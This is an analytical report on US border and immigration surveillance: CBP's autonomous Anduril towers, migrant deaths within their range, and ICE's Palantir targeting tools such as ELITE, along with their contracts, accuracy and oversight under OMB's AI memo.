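U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), part of the budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, gives CBP $6.168 billion for border technology, from drug scanners to aircraft. CBP may spend this money on towers along the southwest or northern border only if it has "tested and accepted" them as autonomous, so suppliers need autonomous towers to compete for it. To qualify, a system must use algorithms to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time" and adjust its operation without continuous human control.

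The section sets no numerical standard for "accurately". CBP runs the test and chooses the pass mark, so it could pass a tower that raised 20 false alarms for every real one. The condition also applies only to this section's money, so CBP could still use other funds for towers that had not passed. The section funds technology on the "southwest, northern, and maritime borders", but its condition on towers mentions only the southwest and northern borders.

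Congress had a sensible reason to require autonomous towers, because CBP already had more cameras than its staff could watch. But in July 2025 a CBP spokesperson confirmed to The Intercept that Anduril was the only approved supplier. The Intercept's *Trump’s Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* calls this essentially a monopoly and notes the company's links to the Trump administration, though it offers no evidence that those links led to the requirement.

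Anduril was the only company with certified towers for about nine months. GDIT (2026) announced in April that its towers had passed CBP's test, and in June that it had won a $71 million order, potentially worth $115 million, for relocatable autonomous towers. A second budget law that June applied the same condition to new money. Identity Week's *The Secure America Act*, summarising a trade association's analysis, still described Anduril as the only certified company, although GDIT had already been certified.

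It is less clear whether Elbit's towers have passed the new test. In July 2025, the company began installing towers that it calls autonomous around Del Rio, Texas, under a contract it had won in 2023. The installations do not show that the towers had passed, because the test requirement depends on which funding pays for them. Elbit later won CBP deals worth $370 million but did not disclose their scope, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elbit secures $370 million deal to strengthen US border security*.

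Anduril still gained a head start. In December 2025, when Anduril was the only certified supplier, CBP gave it a one-year, $363 million contract for more than 200 extended-range towers. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* reports that the company had delivered more than 40 by June 2026 and was building over 15 a month. CBP already had more than 350 of Anduril's standard towers in the field.

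The contract works out at up to $1.8 million a tower. In August 2024, DHS had approved the purchase of up to 42 autonomous towers for $34 million, or about $810,000 each. The newer towers have a longer range and the contract may include other services, so the difference doesn't prove that Anduril used its position to raise prices. Prices on later orders, with GDIT also bidding, will be a better test.

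### How many towers, and at what cost

GAO has published the most useful figures on the programme, but its *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) counts 803 towers in the field in one passage and 830 in another. Only 803 fits its forecast, which adds 1,497 new towers to the existing ones to reach 2,300 by March 2034. The 830 figure is probably a mistake with two digits swapped, although EFF and others have repeated it. GAO's total includes towers on the northern border. EFF's own map of the US-Mexico border, compiled from public records, satellite images and field trips, showed 585 towers by January 2026.

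The earlier plan was for a notional 350 towers with full capabilities. The 2,300 towers now planned will include old towers with new software, but the 1,497 additions will be long-range autonomous towers for coasts and other maritime areas, partly in response to a presidential order on border security. Most of the growth will therefore be far from the desert where CBP first used these towers.

CBP expects about $1 billion for the programme from the 2025 law. This almost certainly won't cover the expansion, although EFF presents it as the full cost. Even at $810,000 each, 1,497 towers would cost $1.2 billion, and at the extended-range price, up to $2.7 billion. The $1 billion also has to pay for upgrades to existing towers.

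The tower programme has operated since it began in 2022 without an approved baseline, the set of cost, schedule and performance targets that DHS normally approves for a large purchase and GAO uses to measure progress. As a result, nobody outside the programme can yet check whether it is over budget. CBP officials blamed the delay on changes in funding and instructions to buy particular towers, and expected approval by January 2026. To simplify approval, they proposed omitting the analysis of whether the programme is affordable and letting the mix of towers vary with each year's budget.

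Some flexibility is reasonable when Congress keeps changing the funding. But officials also told GAO that they had enough money to install towers through fiscal year 2028 and not enough to maintain them, a mismatch that an affordability analysis should expose.

### Broken cameras

Maintenance has already failed on a large scale. According to an internal Border Patrol memo obtained by NBC News in October 2024, about 150 of the 500 cameras in the Remote Video Surveillance System were not working. The Independent reported that officials blamed old equipment and overdue repairs. Responsibility was also split between the Border Patrol, which used the cameras, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which handled the repair contracts.

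The figure describes cameras on one type of tower, so it does not mean a third of all towers were out of service. Two days after the news report, three Republican House members, Green, Higgins and Bishop (2024), wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security that their committee's sources had given different statistics. They still considered the failure severe.

Earlier in the year of the outage, GAO had reported that the programme expected to be 23% short of its operating and support money in 2024 and 36% short in 2025, which increased the risk that towers would stop working. CBP officials have since told GAO that the older towers have been available more of the time since February 2025 because of spare parts and new radars, cameras and power equipment. GAO gives no percentages to show the size of the improvement.

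Autonomy solves only part of the problem. A solar-powered tower needs no diesel deliveries, and its software can monitor a camera feed continuously through the night. But the software cannot classify anything if the camera is broken, and 1,497 more towers will mean many more parts to replace, some of them exposed to salty air.

### Do the towers help agents catch people?

CBP's main argument for autonomous towers is that they save staff time. Watching one screen around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four agents working 40 hours each. Few people do it well, because almost nothing happens. In 2006 the governor of Texas spent $5 million on border cameras and invited the public to watch the feeds online. By 2009, visits to the website had steadily declined.

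GAO has found in several reports that DHS staffing did not keep up with the growing number of cameras and sensors. CBP said in 2022 that it expected autonomous systems to reduce the number of people needed for monitoring. Rodney Scott, who was chief of the Border Patrol when the towers became a programme of record and now leads CBP, told Congress in 2026 that the combination of wall and technology "maximizes the use of our most valuable resource, which is our agents".

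This is a good argument for autonomous towers over towers that somebody has to watch, but a weaker one for building more towers, because an alert is useful only if an agent is close enough to respond. CBP could support the argument by publishing how many hours agents spent at screens before and after an upgrade, and how many alerts led them to anyone.

CBP's formal performance tests for the towers have three requirements, covering detection, availability and data transmission. The tests do not measure whether agents catch the people a tower detects. The older systems met all three requirements, but CBP had not begun testing the programme's future towers by the end of the 2025 financial year.

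GAO found in 2017 that the Border Patrol was "not yet positioned to fully quantify the impact" of its surveillance technology, and repeated its advice to develop measures. Several studies cited by Washington Technology found that the older towers alone did not increase the rate of apprehensions. A 2020 RAND study found that towers in some places made it harder for agents to catch people, because crossers went out of their way to avoid the towers. Longer ranges and faster alerts might change that result, but neither the RAND study nor a later study of avoided routes examined AI-enabled towers.

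Counting apprehensions near a tower cannot show whether it deters crossings or helps agents catch more people. Suppose agents catch 100 people a month on one stretch of border, and 60 after a tower goes up. The tower may have deterred 40 people, or the 40 may have crossed ten miles away. If the count rises to 140, agents may be catching more of the same number of crossers, or more people may be crossing. CBP would need to estimate total crossings on that stretch and neighbouring ones, perhaps from footprints and data from other sensors.

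CBP could learn much more about the towers' effects by choosing at random which suitable sites receive one first. It could then use the sites still waiting to estimate what would have happened without a tower. This would cost little because CBP will be installing towers until 2034 anyway. CBP could also have used the 2024 outage as a rough test by comparing apprehensions near broken cameras with those near working ones, adjusting for older cameras being more likely to fail.

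### San Clemente

Many people live within range of the towers. Nayda Alvarez, whose family owns land on the Rio Grande, told Santana that she had found cameras on the property and, in June 2026, a tower about a quarter of a mile from her house. "Are we expecting a war or something?" she asked. Towers in empty desert raise few privacy objections.

CBP asked San Clemente, a city on the California coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, for permission to install an Anduril tower on a ridge 1.5 miles inland. The agency wants it for spotting boats, but the ridge overlooks most of the city. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026), city officials proposed an agreement forbidding CBP to watch residential neighbourhoods, and CBP refused. It said it would configure the tower to "avoid" scanning them, but it wanted to remain able to track people there during smuggling events.

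CBP had some reason to refuse. Smugglers who land on a beach move inland, and a camera that couldn't show anything past the first row of houses would lose them as they reached a waiting car. But the city would have to trust the agency to use the camera sparingly, with no enforceable limit and, as far as the proposal shows, no outside check. As a compromise, the two sides could have agreed that software would block the view of homes by default, and that agents could lift the block during a pursuit if each use was recorded and the city could inspect the records.

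They also disagree about what happens to the pictures. EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026) quotes a government privacy document that mentions keeping images for 30 days but says of data for training the software that "these records should not be deleted". EFF calls this a contradiction. CBP could mean that it deletes most images after 30 days and keeps some for training, which would be consistent. Residents would still need to know how it selects those images and whether it removes faces and number plates first, because it could keep a picture of someone's garden indefinitely.

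The city has reason to be cautious, given CBP's record. The Intercept reports that in 2024 GAO found the tower programme had "failed to address all six of the main privacy protections" that should have applied. One of these was that DHS should collect only personal information directly relevant and necessary to its purpose. Pictures of most of San Clemente would be difficult to justify under that rule if the tower is meant to find boats.

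People who live near the border compare surveillance towers with different alternatives. Supporters consider towers cheaper and more humane than a wall. In the Big Bend area of Texas, CBP dropped plans for a 30-foot barrier in the most sensitive areas after opposition from both parties, and now proposes patrol roads, vehicle barriers and detection technology there. A tower intrudes less on the landscape than a steel fence but more on the privacy of people living nearby, so choosing towers over a fence is more attractive in a national park than in a coastal city.

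### Drones that answer an alert

An agent who receives an alert may be an hour's drive away, so the Border Patrol uses drones for a closer look. It had roughly 500 small drones by December 2025, according to DroneXL (2025). Agents currently usually launch them after the dispatch centre passes on the alert.

In procurement records published on 6 November 2026, the Border Patrol asked companies about drones that would respond automatically. According to Rahman, a drone would launch from a docking station within five minutes of an alert from a tower or another sensor, with a goal of three minutes. It would use AI to find and follow several targets by day or night, send live video and locations to agents, and return to its dock to recharge. Someone walking at three miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in five minutes, so a drone from a nearby dock would have a good chance of finding them.

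The drones could spare agents some unnecessary trips. In the earlier example, a drone could reveal the ten animals before anyone drove out. But it would also fly over the 38 people who were there lawfully, including ranch workers on their own land. An agent can now look at the tower's picture and decide that no flight is necessary, but an automatic launch would happen before anyone made that decision.

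The records do not show that CBP has decided to buy or use the drones. It is still finding out what companies can offer and may invite some to give demonstrations, so it can still require an agent to approve each launch.

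## Deaths within range of the surveillance towers

The US government has promised that its towers would save lives as well as catch people, because an agent who knows where someone is walking can reach them before the heat kills them. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego, a local news site, published an investigation comparing the towers' locations with where people had died. Between 2015 and early 2026, more than 1,050 people died within the advertised range of a tower, according to a summary by the news site Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). More than 110 of them died near autonomous towers that Anduril had built since 2021.

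### How the journalists made the count

CBP does not publish a complete map of its towers, and no agency keeps a complete list of the dead. The journalists spent 15 months assembling both. The aid group Humane Borders had data on more than 1,700 deaths in Arizona, and another group, No More Deaths, supplied nearly 1,000 cases from California, New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Texas.

The rest of Texas was the biggest gap, because each county there investigates its own deaths and the state does not put the records online. From July 2025 the journalists asked sheriffs in 17 Texas counties for their files. Fourteen counties sent usable records, more than 4,000 pages in total, and some charged between $300 and $1,300. These files added more than 1,500 cases. Removing deaths without a precise enough location left nearly 4,000 cases overall, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review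 Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026).

For the towers, they started with EFF's database, which listed about 600. They then searched satellite images from different dates to find out when each tower had appeared, so they could tell whether it was standing when a person died. They also needed the date of death, which is often uncertain because a body can lie in the desert for months. Greg Hess, who directs the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona, advised them on estimating it from descriptions of the body and the scene.

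MIT Technology Review considers its total an undercount because some towers are missing from the map and the installation dates are inexact (*MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers*, 2026). The missing towers do make the total too low, but inexact dates could make it too high or too low. If a tower is dated too early, the total could include deaths that happened before it existed.

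### José Morales Bernal

José Morales Bernal crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday. O'Donnell and Guo (2026) write in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* that he walked within range of three newly installed Anduril towers that morning, and that his crossing "should have triggered a chain of technological alerts and human responses". He died 360 feet from the nearest tower. Landfill workers spotted him before the Border Patrol did, and an autopsy concluded that he died of exposure.

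He was within the towers' range. A camera built to see for miles may have a blind spot near its mast, but he had to cross more distant ground to get there, and two other towers were in range. His death is strong evidence that something failed, but it does not show what. It also fits a wider pattern along that part of the border. The leader of a No More Deaths study of New Mexico and far west Texas told Tribuno del Pueblo that it was "shocking how close to help a lot of people died".

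### Which part of the system failed?

Lillian Perlmutter, who reported the California part of the investigation, says that either the system did not detect these people in distress, or it did and "officials offered no response" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *She Died at the San Diego Border*). A failure to detect someone can have several causes, each needing a different remedy.

| Failure | Evidence that it happens | Remedy |
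|---|---|---|
| The sensors miss the person | Agents and officials described towers that failed to capture crossings | A better position, better sensors or another tower |
| The software labels the person as something else | They described groups of people classed as cattle | Retraining and testing the software |
| The tower is broken | About 30% of the older remote cameras were not working in October 2024 | Repairs |
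| Nobody answers the alert | Agents said there were too few of them to respond | More agents, or a higher priority for rescues |

CBP's plan for almost 1,500 more towers mainly addresses the first of these failures. Broken equipment cannot explain most deaths near the older cameras, unless cameras failed unusually often where people died. If 30% of the cameras were typically out of order, about 70% of those deaths would have happened near a working camera.

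The software can mistake people for cattle, and it can also mistake cattle for people, which sends agents out unnecessarily. If CBP makes the same software stricter to reduce these false alarms, it will usually miss more people. A missed person may die, while a false alarm wastes an hour of an agent's time, so the agency should accept many false alarms in hot weather.

Even a correct alert may not help someone in trouble, because the towers are designed to detect people rather than distress. An overworked agent might reasonably ignore a lone walker and expect a colleague to catch him further north. If the walker then collapses, the radar may no longer pick him up, because it detects movement.

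CBP could often find out which failure occurred by checking its own alerts. But it has no procedure for investigating whether surveillance should have detected someone who died, and it usually deletes footage after 30 days unless it opens an internal review. Searchers often find bodies after the footage has been deleted. CBP could keep a log of each alert's time, place and label for much longer, which would raise fewer privacy concerns than keeping pictures of San Clemente's gardens. It could also ask an agent to walk the last mile of Morales Bernal's route and see whether the towers raised an alert.

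According to Newsroom America, Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower failed to detect someone. Anduril is right about detection, because a tower may have sent an alert that nobody answered. Its point about CBP is less convincing when the fault lies in the classification software, which Anduril supplies.

CBP assistant commissioner Hilton Beckham said the agency evaluates the towers on detection, coordination of the response, agents' safety and mission outcomes. CBP's formal tests cover only detection. Neither CBP nor Anduril gave substantive answers to the journalists' detailed questions. Local officials in Big Bend, Texas, approved a request for access in July 2026, but DHS headquarters refused it.

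### What "within range" proves

A tower does not necessarily detect everything within its advertised range. Half the area of a circle with an eight-mile radius lies more than 5.6 miles from the centre, so many deaths "within range" may have happened far from a tower, with a ridge or canyon wall in between.

Graciela Gómez Hernández, 30, crossed into California from the eastern edge of Tijuana on 14 September 2025 and was lost within a couple of hours (Perlmutter, *She died at the San Diego border*, 2026). That afternoon she messaged her family that she could not go on. *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a General Dynamics tower stood a mile from where she died, and a newer Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away but behind a hill. A map of the towers' ranges would include her in both, although the hill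 probably hid her from the Anduril tower. The Border Patrol did not say whether the General Dynamics tower was working. A team collected her remains about two weeks later, so CBP could probably still have saved any footage.

Times of San Diego counted at least 138 cases over four years in which searchers in California found remains within range of a tower. MIT Technology Review then used a terrain model to estimate that a tower had a clear line of sight to more than half of those places. This lowers the number of deaths that the towers could plausibly have prevented, but if only half of the 1,050 people along the whole border died in view of a tower, that would still be more than 500. The proportion could be higher on flatter land than in the mountains east of San Diego, but even where the terrain was clear, a tower could miss someone because of trees, fog or a camera pointing the other way.

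The place where searchers find a body is also a poor guide to where a tower might have detected the person. Someone who died behind a hill may have first walked for hours across open ground, so the line-of-sight test can miss an earlier chance to help. A river can also carry a drowned person into the range of a tower they never passed. These errors may not cancel out, so the 1,050 deaths cannot be read as 1,050 missed detections. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Failures in US Border Surveillance* (2026) goes too far in describing the dead as people who "moved through areas watched by these towers".

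The count also includes only people who died. If 200 people collapsed near towers and alerts helped agents save 150 of them, while agents saved only 80 of 200 on similar land without towers, the towers would have saved 70 lives. A count of deaths near the towers would show only the 50 people who died. No one can make this comparison until CBP publishes how many rescues began with a tower alert.

The investigation also does not compare land near towers with similar land that has none. About 26% of the deaths in the dataset happened within range of a tower. Deaths would be rarer near towers than elsewhere if those ranges covered 40% of the land where people cross, but more common if they covered 10%. Even a higher rate near towers may only reflect CBP's placing them where many people cross. The investigation therefore cannot show whether a tower makes death more or less likely. It does show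 that people often die where CBP's equipment was supposed to find them, and that CBP does not routinely ask why.

### Routes outside the towers' view

Earlier research looked at people who avoid the towers. In 2019 Samuel Chambers, Geoff Boyce, Sarah Launius and Alicia Dinsmore published a study of a busy crossing corridor in southern Arizona. They modelled the energy needed to walk across different kinds of terrain, then compared the results with the positions of surveillance equipment, the routes migrants took and the places where searchers had recovered remains.

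Undark (2021) reports that Chambers and Boyce got data on deaths from the Pima County medical examiner and on migrants' movements from No More Deaths, which maintains water and supply stations in the desert. The four researchers found a significant correlation between surveillance technology, routes and deaths. They concluded that towers and ground sensors had pushed people into harsher terrain. Coda Story notes that people faced a greater risk of dehydration and heat exposure there. Chambers told Context, in *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*, that more bodies were turning up in remote areas outside the towers' range.

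This is reasonable evidence of displacement, but it comes from one corridor, and the water stations indicate migrants' movements only where volunteers have put them. Fences also changed people's routes, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of towers. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border*, a study of Arizona before and after the Secure Fence Act of 2006, found a substantial increase in deaths after the Act, with clusters both near the new fencing and far from it, and concluded that fences led people to take more dangerous routes.

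Boyce also cites a rise in desert deaths from 220 per 100,000 apprehensions in 2016 to 318 in 2020. This suggests the journey became more dangerous, but the ratio also rises when agents catch a smaller share of the people who cross. If that share had fallen from 60% to about 42%, the ratio would have risen by the same amount with no change in the danger.

Both findings can be true. A canyon three miles from a tower may be within its advertised range but hidden from its cameras, so a death there would count in the 2026 investigation and also fit the theory that people die while avoiding the cameras. Towers do not divert everyone. Newsroom America describes some migrants who take longer and more dangerous routes and others who hurry through areas under surveillance. However, the displacement theory does not explain the California deaths in places with a clear line of sight.

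The total effect on deaths depends on how many people decide not to cross. Suppose 10,000 people a year cross an open valley and two in every 1,000 die, or 20 people. If, after a tower goes up, 2,000 people stay at home, 3,000 still use the valley and 5,000 go through mountains where the risk is three times as high, deaths would rise to 36, six of them in the valley. If instead 7,000 stayed at home, 1,000 used the valley and 2,000 went through the mountains, deaths would fall to 14. The 2020 RAND study concluded that the towers' likely deterrent effect mattered more than the extra information they gave agents. It also concluded that the outcomes that would show the towers' success "are not directly observable".

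Border officials told Context that smugglers are to blame for the deaths, and that agents need surveillance technology to find and save people. Smugglers do abandon customers who cannot keep up, and heat is often the medical cause of death. Both facts are consistent with the research on displacement, because a smuggler who wants to avoid a tower will choose the hotter and steeper route. US officials expected this. In a later paper, Boyce and Chambers cite public statements and archived documents in which officials said that border infrastructure would funnel migrants towards more remote and difficult routes and so deter others. Officials can fairly blame smugglers for leaving people behind, but the government still has to count the danger of the new routes among the harms of its own policy.

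### How many people die

The government and its critics also disagree about the number of deaths along the border. CBP reported recovering the remains of 7,805 people between the late 1990s and September 2019, according to In These Times' *Biden's Invisible Border Wall*. Researchers cited by The Intercept (2023) estimated that at least 10,000 people had died over 25 years.

No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Database* is the most detailed attempt to check the official figures. It covers deaths from 1998 to October 2026 and combines the files of medical examiners, coroners, justices of the peace and sheriffs with two Border Patrol datasets, which the group calls "very flawed". When the group released an earlier version, the *US-Mexico Border Death Map and Database* (2025), it said it had documented 20% to 40% more deaths than CBP, depending on the area.

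No More Deaths campaigns against US border policy, but most of its sources are local officials with no obvious reason to inflate the number. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because the database also covers deaths in custody, during pursuits and in falls from the border wall. Poor record-keeping almost certainly explains another part, since GAO found that the Border Patrol had not recorded many deaths in its own tracking system.

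The rules for counting may also exclude people. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reports that a researcher named Tippin found that official data leave out migrants who drown in El Paso's canals and those whom civilians, local rescuers or the Texas National Guard find in the desert. If CBP applied that rule in New Mexico, it would have left out Morales Bernal, because landfill workers found him. Checking the official figures is also expensive. When Tippin asked for records of deaths in the desert as well as drownings, he received a bill for more than $100,000.

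Estimates that include missing people are much less certain. Some advocates say US border policy has killed or "disappeared" as many as 80,000 people, which would mean about nine missing people for every body CBP had recovered by 2019. In 2025, No More Deaths wrote of "tens of thousands" of lost or missing people, but its current database refers to "unknown thousands". The newer wording is better supported, since a missing person may have died, reached a city under another name or returned home without telling anyone.

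## ICE's targeting software and the defence companies that supply it

ICE handles most immigration enforcement away from the border. It usually knows the names of the people it wants to deport, because they once applied for asylum, overstayed a visa or received a removal order from a judge, but it often lacks their current addresses. The last address on file may be years old, and the new one may be in a police report or held by an agency unrelated to immigration. ICE pays Palantir, an American data-analysis company that also works for armies and intelligence agencies, to find and join such records.

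### From a file to a pin on a map

Palantir's main system at ICE is Investigative Case Management (ICM), the official record of cases run by Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch that deals with smuggling and other crime. OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, which closely follows ICE's own justification for the purchase, describes what ICM does. The system merges duplicate entries so that each person has one record, lets agents search by phone number or address, and shows connections between cases. It also shares data with CBP and connects to a system that tracks final removal orders.

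In April 2025 ICE ordered an addition called the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS, to help its deportation officers choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country without being deported, and manage each case from identification to removal. ICE's stated priorities were affiliates of international criminal organisations, violent criminals and visa overstayers, who probably far outnumber the other two groups.

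A third product, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), comes installed on every deportation officer's phone, according to five ICE officials cited in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). It is unclear whether ICE bought ELITE as part of ImmigrationOS, according to *From Records to Raids*, a legal analysis of the tool (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026).

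ELITE uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to extract addresses from arrest records and warrants and put them into a standard format. For example, a man whom a judge ordered to leave the country in 2019 may have moved since then. If police arrested him in 2023 for driving without a licence and typed his new address into a report, the model could extract it. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the entry for ELITE in DHS's public AI inventory, mentions no other use of AI in the tool.

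ELITE also receives addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which revealed the tool in January 2026 using internal ICE material. EFF points out that this department includes Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The missing address could therefore come from a form that the roofer's wife filled in to get treatment for their child.

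ICE's ELITE software shows officers a map with pins for possible targets. Officers can open a dossier on each person, which includes a "confidence score" for the current address. ICE has not published how ELITE calculates the score or how often it is right, so a score of 80 may not mean an 80% chance that the person lives there. ICE could test this by checking a random sample of addresses at each score against fresh evidence. If only 40% of the addresses scored at 80 were correct, officers would know to treat that score as a 40% chance.

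Even an accurate score doesn't show whether ICE is legally allowed to deport the person. The roofer might have reopened his case since 2019 and won. If there is an 80% chance that he lives at the address and, independently, a 70% chance that the removal order is still valid, there is a 56% chance that he lives there and can be deported.

### The apartment complex in Woodburn

The best evidence of how officers use ELITE is sworn testimony about arrests in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* quotes federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai's opinion of 27 February 2026. ICE's Portland office had directed a team to an apartment complex. In a group chat, one officer called it "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or "immigration nexus". A person could have an "immigration nexus"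 just from having once dealt with the immigration authorities, even if they had since become a citizen. According to the testimony, ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate".

The officers read out number plates to a colleague, who looked them up. When a man got into a white van whose owner was on a target list, they followed it without confirming who was driving. They later relied on claims about possible smuggling or trafficking, which the judge called unfounded and pretextual.

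404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* quotes an officer identified as JB, who said that officers using the map to choose a location would go to "a more dense population" and not to a house with one pin and a 10% likelihood that the person lived there. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

For a team with that target, it makes sense to go where there are the most pins, even if most of them are wrong. On average, a house with one pin that has a 60% chance of being right will contain 0.6 people on the list, while an apartment complex with 30 pins, each with a 10% chance, will contain three. But if 300 people live in the complex, an officer who stops a resident at random has only a one in 100 chance of choosing someone on the list.

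*Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a hostile blog post about ELITE's leaked manual, quotes a warning from Palantir that the tool is "not for mass prioritization of locations". If the quotation is accurate, ICE used the software in a way Palantir had advised against. But Palantir made that use easy by supplying a map that displays many people at once, when it could have limited each search to one named person.

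Kasubhai barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting officer first determines that the person is likely to escape before a warrant can be issued. The government appealed on 6 April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Its lawyers had argued that ICE's acting director had already told officers in a January memo to make and document this assessment. The order does not restrict ELITE, so officers in Oregon can still follow its leads.

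### Mobile Fortify

Officers in Woodburn also used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph of someone's face with images in government databases. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* traces the app to technology developed for CBP officers who check people entering or leaving the country.

A street search is harder than an airport check, where the software may only have to compare a traveller with the passengers on one flight. If the chance of a false match with any single photograph were one in a million, a search of 300 photographs would almost never produce a false match, but a search of 100 million would produce about 100.

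One officer photographed the lead plaintiff, whom the court papers call M-J-M-A-. The first search returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". The second returned a different person. The judge noted that only fingerprinting would have provided certainty.

### Contracts without competition

ICE added ImmigrationOS to an existing Palantir order, so it did not have to invite bids. ICE's official notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), gives the award date as 11 April 2025 and the legal authority as "Urgency". The first five and a half months cost $30 million. On 25 September ICE awarded a follow-on contract for licences and maintenance, according to ExecutiveGov. OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support* puts the follow-on contract's value at $29.9 million. The potential value of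 the underlying case-management order has risen from $95.9 million to $159.4 million, according to HigherGov, a contracts database.

ICE argued that Palantir's software already processed the necessary data and had security approval, which can take months to get. That was a reasonable argument for a prototype due in less than six months, but it is weaker for the long-term future of ICM, because ICE had time to consider other suppliers. The agency asked companies for information in July 2024, received more than fifty responses and watched demonstrations. In June 2025 it announced that it still expected to buy from Palantir alone, according to a copy of the notice in SAM Daily (2025). A contract listing, *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) Investigative Case Management (ICM)*, shows that in January 2026 ICE was pursuing a sole-source deal to modernise the system.

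Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues warn that depending on a supplier can become the reason to depend on it further. Any rival to Palantir would have to move years of case files and retrain thousands of users, and the cost of switching grows with each contract extension. ICE could limit that cost by requiring Palantir to store records in a format that other companies' software can read.

### Shared suppliers, and what they prove

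Palantir and Anduril, the maker of CBP's autonomous towers, both do much of their business with the armed forces. In August 2025 the US Army announced an agreement to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years, combining 75 contracts into one. Palantir also supplies the Maven Smart System, which gathers satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, uses AI to identify possible military targets, and displays them on a map. Anduril makes attack drones, missiles and equipment for shooting down drones. In March 2025 the Marine Corps gave it a counter-drone contract worth up to $642 million over ten years, compared with the $363 million that CBP agreed to pay for its extended-range towers.

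| | Palantir | Anduril |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and border work | ICM, ImmigrationOS and ELITE for ICE | Surveillance towers for CBP |
| Military work | Army software agreement, Maven | Attack drones, missiles, counter-drone systems |
| Documented link between the two | The same company adapts its commercial software for both | Lattice software combines sensor data in both |
| Not established | That ICE and the Army share data through Palantir | That CBP's images help to train weapons |

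Palantir and Anduril are also connected. Three of Anduril's founders, Trae Stephens, Matt Grimm and Brian Schimpf, previously worked at Palantir, and an investment firm led by Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel was an early investor in Anduril.

ELITE and Maven have similar designs. Both combine data from many sources, put possible targets on a map and leave a person to choose among them. This similarity does not show that the Army can read ICE's files, because organisations can use the same software without sharing data. Palantir has long told critics that it does not own or sell its customers' data and that each customer controls access. ICE's justification for ImmigrationOS describes data sharing with CBP but does not mention the Army.

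Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, uses court records from Maine to show how ICE's data on individuals can enter CBP's screening. If ICE creates a record on someone who watches its officers at work, that person could later face extra questions at an airport.

Shared software is not enough evidence that organisations share a purpose. In *‘Domestic Terrorism’*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Palantir did research for the US Army on predicting protests before it agreed to build ICE's platform, and asks whether the company's tools now target dissent. The Army research does not show that ELITE tracks protesters.

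Shared suppliers can influence how border agencies work even if the agencies and the military exchange no data. A company can spread its development costs over both markets and sell a border agency a more advanced system than the agency could afford to develop alone. But the product may suit military customers, who seldom have to justify a choice of target to a court. ICE officers need software that records why it suggested someone and how good the evidence was, because they have to justify their arrests.

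The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some Palantir employees were discussing whether to end the contract if ICE used the technology for extrajudicial actions or violated the company's civil liberties principles. A spokeswoman declined to comment. DHS said that Palantir had been its contractor for 14 years and that the department chose technology to meet "operational and mission demands".

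### What counts as "high-impact" AI

The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI that could seriously affect people. The White House budget office, OMB, issued it in April of that year. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses qualify, including risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, facial recognition and tracking people's physical location.

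For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions
- assess its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and have someone outside the development team review the assessment
- monitor its performance and any harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer those affected a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal
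- let users and the public give feedback

Agencies had a year to document their compliance with these requirements, and must stop using any high-impact function that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if the officer determines in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

ELITE is exempt from all seven requirements because DHS lists it as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". The department argues that the AI only produces addresses in a standard format, that officers check them before acting, and that enforcement decisions depend on the full investigation.

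The memorandum's wording undermines the argument based on human review, because it allows a high-impact rating "whether there is or is not human oversight". It also refers to "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one principal basis. DHS begins its justification with that phrase but ends by denying that the AI is "a primary basis", which sounds like a stricter test.

One footnote supports DHS's position by allowing AI to be used in a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, provided that its output is not a principal basis for the decision. If the language model copies the roofer's address from a warrant and the officer then reads the warrant, the officer is relying on the warrant, so DHS is probably right that this use of AI is not high-impact.

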